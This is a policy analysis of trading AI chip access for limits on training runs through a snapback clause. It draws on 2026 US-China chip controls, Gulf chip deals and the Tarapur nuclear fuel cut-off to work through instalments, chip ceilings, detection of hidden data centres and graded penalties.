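TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, while foreign suppliers' share will fall from 34 to 21 percent (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's share had fallen to zero, but TrendForce's foreign figure also includes AMD and other firms.

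Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market exaggerates China's self-sufficiency, because it rises whenever the government keeps foreign chips out, even if Chinese factories make no more than before. Output and quality are better measures, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia on both.

Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models, but Tom's Hardware reports that they probably still train their most advanced ones on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and failed. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports his claim without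 confirming it.

Much of China's remaining dependence is on chips it rents in other countries. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. China has reduced its purchases of American chips much faster than its use of them. This dependence is unusually useful for a penalty because a supplier can cut off rented chips quickly. The United States is trying to end this access with its rule of November 2026, without asking for any limit on AI in return.

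Besides the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, lithography limits China's own chip production. China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so its factories use older deep-ultraviolet ones, which need several passes to print the finest patterns.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on these older machines with American ones. The Senate has included it in its annual defence bill. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says such restrictions are probably "a pretty big red line" for China. His remark suggests that China would value access to the machines more than access to H200s. But offering the machines would be riskier for the supplier, because they could make chips for years after a breach.

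### Are chip controls worth anything in a negotiation?

A supplier that wants to trade chips for limits on AI has to withhold the chips until it gets the limits. There is evidence that withholding them once had some bargaining value. Former Biden administration officials told reporters that at AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the removal of American chip controls. In January 2026, the United States approved H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent charge, which gave up part of what it might have traded for limits on AI.

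Some observers think the remaining controls are still valuable. Jyh-An Lee, a law professor in Hong Kong, says semiconductors may be the most valuable asset in which the United States still leads, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Another argument for withholding chips is that the United States can lift each restriction only once unless it reimposes it, and each reimposition invites retaliation.

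Chatham House doubts that AI chips are the best thing to bargain with. It cites DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, as an example of how developers adapt. It also criticises American policy as erratic, because one president tightened the export controls, the next relaxed many of them, and Congress has been trying to tighten them again. A state receiving chips would have to wonder whether a concession made to one president would still earn it chips under the next.

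Despite its title, the piece is mainly about whether controls slow China down, and contains little about what China would concede to have them lifted. China could still gain from the removal of leaky controls, because buying chips legally costs less than buying from smugglers, comes with technical support and lets a company plan a large data centre. The orders for two million H200s suggest that Chinese companies valued legal access highly, although their government valued it less.

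In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would keep chip access out of AI safety talks. They want technical experts from both countries to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without making one side's actions depend on the other's. They reject a deal in which China would get more powerful chips for restricting its open-source models, and they warn that China would see pressure over those models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

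Their model for exchanging good practice is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for accepting that principle, so neither needed to threaten the other. This approach suits precautions that both states would take anyway, but it includes no penalty for breaking limits. A snapback clause is meant for limits that a state would be tempted to break.

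Supporters of tough controls may not want to trade them away either. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. But he also wants tighter export controls, to maintain the largest possible lead over China, and would keep them out of the safety talks.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about China. Chinese officials demanded an end to the controls in 2024, but in 2026 their government was rationing chips that the United States had agreed to sell.

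### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would begin a dialogue on AI. Neither of the next two meetings produced a deal on chips.

Before and during Xi's visit to Washington in September, officials discussed trade and AI separately. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the US had taken all national security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. He added that nobody had raised the controls in the AI talks, which led to a communication channel for AI incidents. China did not mention the controls in its list of eight results from the summit.

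Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, found this strange because Xi had regularly raised export controls with Biden. He attributed the change mainly to China's growing confidence in its own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, offered another explanation in The Korea Times: both governments face domestic pressure not to be seen making concessions. If he is right, the silence does not prove that China has lost interest.

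The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its rule on rented computing power. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned chips. But Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. By then the chips would have lost much of their value, so China would have less to lose if the United States withdrew access.

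Chip controls are already part of another bargain. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes an understanding in the 2025 US-China truce that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals. But CNN cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States remain about 75 percent below their level before China's restrictions.

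A chip-access snapback clause could conflict with this truce. Triolo says that Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the truce and would retaliate by restricting rare earths. If the United States restored controls because China had trained a forbidden model, China could accuse the United States of breaking its trade promise, and the two governments would then be disputing both breaches at once.

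American politics also makes a promise to sell chips less believable. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and many of them want stricter technology controls after the Nvidia scandal. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China's priority is to stop further controls. A government with that aim might accept a clause freezing existing rules, even if it had little interest in buying more chips.

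### States without a chip industry

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are investing heavily in AI but do not make AI chips, and they have no equivalent of China's dominance in rare earths. In November 2025 the United States approved the export of tens of thousands of advanced chips to the two countries. The office of Rep. Gregory Meeks published a letter that values the chips at about $1 billion and objects to both countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

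The Commerce Department allowed one company in each country, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements that BIS would oversee. Under a broader agreement in May 2025, the Emirates had also promised to align its national-security rules more closely with American ones, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. These published conditions concern security, diversion and investment, and do not limit the models that the recipients may train.

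Accepting a limit on training would be a smaller step for these Gulf states than for China, because they already accept American supervision of their chips. But the chip deliveries could quickly give them the means to break the limit. If each Blackwell chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 35,000 of them equal about 87,500 H100s, which could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 33 days at 40 percent of peak speed. A cut-off after that delivery could still block a Gulf state's later expansion, but it would come too late to prevent the run.

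Singapore's response to the November rule shows how a dependent state may behave. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, in The Straits Times, reports that the government said it was studying the rule and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for its companies. Singapore did not threaten to retaliate, although the exemption for American cloud companies gave it a strong commercial reason to object. A state in this position might welcome a treaty that guaranteed its supply in return for clear obligations, because it already has to meet American conditions without any guarantee.

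Customers can lose access even when they have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, so the company withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July that it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order covered models, but it also gives governments that import chips a reason to worry.

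Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, and to spread that infrastructure among like-minded states. Few of these states could soon replace Nvidia as a supplier, because Huawei makes too few chips even for China. But even without designing their own chips, they could buy from several cloud providers, host more of their own machines and stockpile chips, all of which would weaken a later penalty.

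### Is conditional access coercive?

China's foreign ministry called the November rule a typical case of economic coercion. Critics could object to a snapback clause for the same reason. A few rich states control a technology that others increasingly need, and they would use that control to decide what everyone else may build. A recipient state's consent would mean less if refusing left its companies and hospitals far behind. The pressure would grow after it signed, as more of its economy came to rely on the chips.

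The usual reply is that states are already denied chips by default. The United States refuses to sell China its best chips and requires licences for many other countries, so a conditional offer gives them a new option. Belfield makes a version of this argument about China. A state that dislikes the terms can decline them and be no worse off.

This argument works reasonably well for China and Blackwell chips, but less well for a country such as Malaysia, where companies could buy advanced chips fairly freely until November 2026. If the United States first required a licence and then offered easier access in return for limits on AI, Malaysia would be accepting those limits to recover something it had recently lost. The supplier sets both the offer and the access a country has without it, so comparing the two cannot by itself show that the offer is fair. The supplier would also have to show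 that it had good reason to restrict the chips, for example because the buyer was passing them on to others.

The objection is much weaker if the supplier accepts the same limits. The MIRI draft would ban large training runs in the United States as well as in the countries that buy its chips, and O'Keefe would hold every member to common safety standards. In 2026, however, American policy leaned against such limits. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. A country asked to limit its own models in return for chips would want to know which statement applied to American models.

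## How would the clause have to be written?

Suppose a supplier state delivers 100,000 H100s every quarter, and the recipient starts a forbidden training run after one year. By then it has 400,000 chips. If the other parties need six months to detect the breach and decide what to do, another 200,000 chips arrive, so the violator has 600,000 when the supply stops.

The parties could reduce that total by making deliveries smaller or acting faster. The table assumes chips arrive evenly through each quarter. Its last column shows how long a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take if the chips the violator had at the start ran at 40 percent of peak speed.

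| Chips per quarter | Time to detect and decide | Chips when the breach begins | Chips when deliveries stop | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 months | 400,000 | 600,000 | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 3 months | 400,000 | 500,000 | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 400,000 | 433,000 | 7 days |
| 50,000 | 6 months | 200,000 | 300,000 | 14 days |
| 25,000 | 6 months | 100,000 | 150,000 | 29 days |
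| 25,000 | 1 month | 100,000 | 108,000 | 29 days |

Faster detection can keep at most 200,000 chips from the violator, because the other 400,000 arrived before the breach. Cutting each delivery to 25,000 chips would keep 450,000 from it. But in every row of the table, the violator finishes the run before the supply stops.

### Instalments and ceilings

A supplier could limit each instalment to what the recipient currently needs. Under the Hyde Act of 2006, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, any reserve of nuclear fuel provided to India should similarly match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". Need is harder to determine for chips, because engineers can calculate how much fuel a reactor will use, while an AI company can nearly always use more chips.

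Electricity would be a more practical measure of need. Inspectors could confirm that the last instalment of chips is running and that a declared building has enough power for the next one. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, an instalment of 25,000 would need 25 megawatts. These checks would stop a recipient from stockpiling unused chips, but a recipient that kept building data centres could keep receiving more.

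The agreement would therefore also need a ceiling on the number of chips a recipient may hold. The parties could set it at the largest number that could not finish a forbidden run before they respond:

ceiling = training limit ÷ (operations per second per chip × response time in seconds)

With a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, a response time of six months gives a ceiling of about 16,000 chips, and one month gives about 96,000. A recipient that wants more chips therefore has a reason to accept intrusive inspections, which let the supplier safely offer more.

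The United States has already approved chips equivalent to about 87,500 H100s for each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. That amount would fit under the higher ceiling but is more than five times the lower one. China already has over a million chips, so a ceiling could restrain it only if it gave up most of them.

The ceiling would have to cover every chip the recipient controls, including those it makes itself or rents abroad. It would also have to fall as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the ceiling of 16,000 would drop to about 5,300 after one year. A recipient at its ceiling could still modernise by trading in old chips for new ones with the same total computing power.

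A ceiling only gives other states time to act. The response would still have to include a way to stop the run, such as disconnecting chips in another country or refusing to renew offline licences.

### Finding the breach

None of these terms takes effect until someone finds the breach. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing an AI agreement into three problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** inspectors make sure that known data centres do not break the limits.
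- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** officials make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored data centre.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** investigators find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden capacity to become the hardest of these problems as dangerous models come to need less computation. Inspectors can watch a known data centre and cut its power if necessary, and officials can track new chips from the few factories that make them. But an investigator looking for hidden chips may not even know which country to search.

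Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house roughly 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 15 percent. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so governments could probably find many more. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

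Small sites are hardest to find because they look like ordinary buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, but a smaller one can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the largest run each site could complete in about ten months at 40 percent of peak speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from above | Largest run in ten months |
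|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10²⁴ FLOP |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are not much more help. By one estimate, the world has at most about 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a state hiding a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

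The training limit affects how hard a breach is to detect. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a single container could hold enough chips for a breach. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator would need a site large enough to be visible by satellite, unless they disguised it or divided the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips.

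A snapback clause could give this tracking legal force by requiring the recipient to declare every chip before the first delivery and treating any chip that later goes missing as a breach. Inspectors would not have to prove what the recipient had done with the chip, which could shorten the decision by months. Chips that the recipient hid before signing would still be missed, so the most thorough search should come before the first delivery.

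### Nuclear fuel and the Tarapur cut-off

Governments have supplied nuclear technology on similar terms for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025), American cooperation agreements with states outside the five recognised nuclear powers must normally include a right of return, which lets the United States demand its material and equipment back if the other state explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. American law also requires the government to stop nuclear exports to a country that does either of these things or materially violates its cooperation agreement. The president can waive the cut-off on security grounds, and Congress then has 60 days to object.

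Stopping deliveries leaves the violator with the chips it has already received, so the clause could include a right to demand their return. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) shows how slow and expensive a return could be. Under that agreement, the state demanding the return must first hold consultations, then pay the fair market value and the costs of removal before it takes anything away. For 600,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the violator would receive $18 billion. A chip agreement could cancel the payment after a proven breach, but the return would still depend on the violator handing over the chips.

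The United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station. In 1963 it had agreed to provide Tarapur with enriched uranium for 30 years, and India had agreed to use no other enriched uranium there. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes how Congress responded in 1978 with a law requiring most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which India refused to do.

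Fuel deliveries became irregular before they ended. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said that some delays almost amounted to default, as recorded in a debate in India's lower house (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). In June 1980 President Carter overruled the American nuclear regulator and approved two more shipments. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them proceed by 48 votes to 46. Rao told the upper house that only one arrived (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982).

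The test was public, so nobody had to search for evidence, yet the cut-off still took six years. The 1978 law also gave India a strong legal complaint. Rao argued that the United States could not use a new law to change an agreement it had signed 15 years earlier. A chip agreement could avoid this dispute by listing the breaches and their penalties in its text. Each supplier state would write them into its domestic law before the first delivery.

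The cut-off did not achieve much. Tarapur was India's only nuclear power station that needed imported enriched uranium, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha (1978). France took over the deliveries, and China and Russia later supplied fuel. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and in 2012 still did not have all its nuclear material under safeguards.

Stopping supply could also have released India from its own promises. Warren Christopher, the American deputy secretary of state, reportedly warned Congress in 1980 that if the shipments ended, India would probably consider itself free of its obligations and might extract plutonium from the American fuel it already had. The warning comes from a press report that a member read out in the Lok Sabha.

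The 2007 agreement tries to prevent this by keeping safeguards and peaceful-use obligations in force after termination, for as long as the material remains usable in the country. A chip agreement would need the same provision so that inspectors could keep visiting after a cut-off. The violator might expel them anyway, but it could not claim that the end of the agreement allowed it to.

A supplier also loses this penalty as the last delivery approaches. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* accused India of a breach and urged the United States to have France suspend deliveries, because this remedy would end by 1993. It also suggested demanding early repayment of American loans to India. A chip agreement could renew every year to keep several instalments outstanding, or add a financial penalty that does not depend on future deliveries.

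### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A reactor eventually stops without new fuel, but installed AI chips keep working after deliveries end. Chips are therefore more like the reactor than its fuel. The closest equivalents to fuel are cloud services and offline licences, which a recipient has to keep renewing.

Other differences make a chip cut-off look stronger than a fuel cut-off. Tarapur could use French, Chinese or Russian fuel, but no other company can match Nvidia's chips. Stored chips also fall behind newer ones, whereas uranium stays useful in storage.

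Breaches of an AI agreement are also much harder to prove. India's nuclear test in 1974 left no doubt that it had happened, but a government accused of a secret training run could deny it, and the other parties might have to reveal intelligence sources to show that it was lying.

### Binding every supplier

Other countries could supply Tarapur because they had not all agreed to stop. The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 in response to India's test, but the group did not require safeguards on all of a customer's facilities until 1992. China did not join until 2004. Russia stopped supplying Tarapur that year at the group's insistence, then agreed in 2006 to resume, citing an exception for safety.

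Tarapur's first replacement supplier was France, which the United States itself proposed in July 1982. France would take over the American deliveries, and the rest of the 1963 agreement would stay unchanged. This kept India's obligations in place and let the American government obey its own law, but it removed most of the penalty.

Under the Hyde Act, if the United States stops nuclear exports to a country, it should try to prevent other suppliers from replacing those exports. But this is only an American aim and binds nobody else. In 2008, at American request, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its rules. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this left decisions on nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments.

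A chip agreement would therefore need matching commitments from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Each would promise to stop deliveries in response to the same official finding of a violation, and not to grant exceptions or resume sales on its own. The commitments would have to cover memory, chipmaking machines, spare parts and cloud computing as well as finished chips. Otherwise a violator that could no longer buy from Nvidia might import memory for its own chips or rent computing power elsewhere.

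O'Keefe suggests a modern version of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Such a committee could set common rules before any breach, but it could not control a supplier outside the agreement, such as Huawei.

### Keeping the chips in a third state

The supplier could avoid adding to the recipient's stockpile by sending the chips to a third state. The recipient would own or rent them and use them remotely. In the example, all 600,000 chips would stay in the third state, which could cut off the recipient within hours.

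The Hyde Act uses a similar idea to keep the most sensitive nuclear equipment out of purely national plants in India. The United States can license exports to India of equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel only if the equipment goes to a multinational facility in an IAEA-approved programme, or to a joint project on fuel technology that is harder to misuse.

The supplier could withdraw cloud access just as quickly if the chips were in its own territory, but it could also disconnect the recipient for any reason. A third state hosting the chips would protect both sides if it promised to disconnect the recipient if, and only if, there was an official finding of breach. The supplier would have to trust the host to give up a valuable customer when required. Splitting the chips between two hosts would limit the damage if one refused, but the violator would still have the use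 of half of them.

Many governments would not want to send military, medical or tax data abroad, but they might agree to train models in a third state and run them at home. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to make chips suitable mainly for running models. Engineers would connect them in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

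Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology, along with inspectors who could visit the machines. One group of 128 H100s would need about 60 years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run at 40 percent of peak speed. It could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than eight months, so this arrangement would not be enough for an agreement that strict.

### Smaller penalties for smaller breaches

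A supplier may hesitate to end all deliveries over a recipient's late report. If the clause includes no smaller penalty, the supplier will probably do nothing, and the recipient may learn that it can ignore minor rules.

The American nuclear agreement with India allows part of the cooperation to stop while the rest continues. In 2010 the two countries set terms for India to reprocess American-supplied fuel at two new facilities under IAEA safeguards. The United States can suspend this permission by itself, according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010). It could keep supplying reactors and fuel during the suspension. The 2007 agreement requires consultations before such a suspension and allows it only in exceptional circumstances.

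The Hyde Act also distinguishes between a government and its citizens. Exports to India must normally end if an Indian person makes a significant transfer of nuclear or missile technology that breaks international guidelines. The president can let exports continue if the Indian government did not know about the transfer, did not control whoever made it, and is taking legal action. A chip agreement could use the same test when a company secretly breaks the training limit. Punishing the whole country would give its government a reason to help hide the breach.

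A scale of penalties might look like this:

| Breach | Penalty | How the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Late report or delayed inspection | Suppliers hold the next instalment | The recipient submits the report or admits the inspectors |
| Missing chips | Suppliers deduct several times the missing number from later instalments | The recipient accounts for the chips |
| Forbidden run by a private company | Suppliers and hosts cut off the company | The government stops the run and prosecutes |
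| Forbidden run by the state, or expulsion of inspectors | All suppliers stop deliveries, servicing and hosted computing | The recipient meets the terms for return |

A recipient may be willing to accept small penalties and keep breaking the agreement. A state planning a large breach might divert 1,000 chips at a time, accepting the penalty each time, until it had enough for a hidden site. The clause would therefore have to add up small breaches and apply the next level of penalty once they reached a fixed total.

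### India's fuel reserve

After Tarapur, India wanted protection against another cut-off. In the 2007 agreement, the United States promised to support an Indian effort to build a strategic fuel reserve to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two governments would convene other suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them. The agreement also refers to "corrective measures" that India may take to keep its reactors running. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, describes them as India's right.

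India negotiated the fuel reserve to protect itself against a penalty the United States might one day want to use. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, said in 2008 that India could store enough fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. A spokesperson for the governing Congress Party said the reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries stopped cooperating after a nuclear test.

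The American government interpreted the promise differently. President Bush called the fuel assurances political commitments that were not legally binding. The State Department said they covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, and suggested that the United States might not supply enough for a lifetime reserve. The agreement gives no quantity for the reserve and does not define a disruption. This vagueness may have helped both governments sign, but after another nuclear test they would have to argue whether India was entitled to its reserve.

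### Protection against wrongful withdrawal

A recipient of AI chips would have good reason to want similar protection, because the United States has linked chip controls to trade disputes several times and the recipient might lose its supply even if it complied fully. But a large reserve of chips in its own territory would protect it equally well if it broke the agreement. In the delivery example, a reserve equal to one year's deliveries would raise the violator's total from 600,000 chips to a million.

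An assurance could avoid this problem if it applied only when the supplier was at fault. A neutral panel would decide whether the recipient had broken the agreement. If it had, every supplier would have to stop providing computing power. If a supplier stopped without such a finding, the recipient would receive computing power from a reserve in a third state. Other customers could rent the reserve until it was needed, so the chips would not sit idle as they aged.

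The 2007 agreement already makes a finding by the IAEA's board "a crucial factor" if one side wants to end cooperation over a safeguards violation. Other violations count as material only if they meet the definition in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But either side can still terminate the agreement for another reason with a year's notice, and can stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed.

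A chip agreement could not allow deliveries to continue through a year's notice, because another 400,000 chips would arrive in that time. Suppliers could instead hold deliveries for a limited time while the panel investigated. If inspectors raised the alarm after one month and deliveries stopped at once, the violator would have about 433,000 chips instead of 600,000, even if the panel took another five months to decide. If the panel found no breach, the suppliers would deliver the withheld chips before filling other orders.

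A delay can hurt a recipient as much as a refusal, as India found at Tarapur. The 2007 agreement therefore sets deadlines for export licences. If officials cannot process an application within two months, they must explain why on request. After a refusal or a delay of more than four months, the other government can demand urgent consultations, which must begin within 30 days. A chip agreement could use shorter deadlines and treat a missed one as a wrongful withdrawal unless the panel had approved a hold.

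The recipient would also want compensation that did not depend on American goodwill. The United States made ZTE place $400 million in an American bank account as security for its conduct, and a recipient could ask its supplier for a similar deposit. If the supplier delivered 100,000 chips a quarter at $30,000 each, one quarter's deliveries would cost $3 billion. The supplier could deposit that sum with a neutral bank, which would pay the recipient if the withdrawal was found to be wrongful.

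No panel could force an American president to allow exports, and $3 billion would not buy equally good chips from anyone else, so the hosted reserve would matter more than the money. Its size would be a compromise, since three months of computing power would help hospitals and businesses find alternatives but might seem too little to a recipient planning years of AI development.

### A defined way back

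India regained access to American nuclear trade in 2008, 28 years after the Tarapur cut-off. Before that could happen, the Hyde Act required India to provide a credible plan to separate its civilian and military facilities, complete the legal steps for safeguards on the civilian ones, and tighten its export controls, among other things. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree.

Congress wrote this list long after the cut-off, to suit a deal that the two governments had already announced, and dropped its original demand for safeguards on every facility. A state that had lost access to chips could conclude from this history that it should wait until the supplier wants better relations.

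A snapback clause could list in advance the terms on which a violator would regain access. The violator would have to stop the forbidden run, account for every chip, and readmit inspectors. It would also have to delete the model, though nobody could prove that it had not kept a copy. Suppliers could then restore access in stages, starting with hosted computing, which they could easily withdraw again. Chip deliveries would follow, under a lower limit.

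The violator should not receive the instalments it missed. In the example, it would permanently lose 400,000 chips from a one-year suspension. Restoring them would turn the penalty into a delay, even though the violator might still have its forbidden model.

The panel would decide when the violator had met the terms, and suppliers would have to resume deliveries by a fixed date. Otherwise, one government could prolong the penalty to win trade concessions. The clause would also need a minimum suspension that no supplier could shorten alone. This would make it harder for a president to lift the penalty after a few weeks in return for rare earths, unless the other suppliers agreed.
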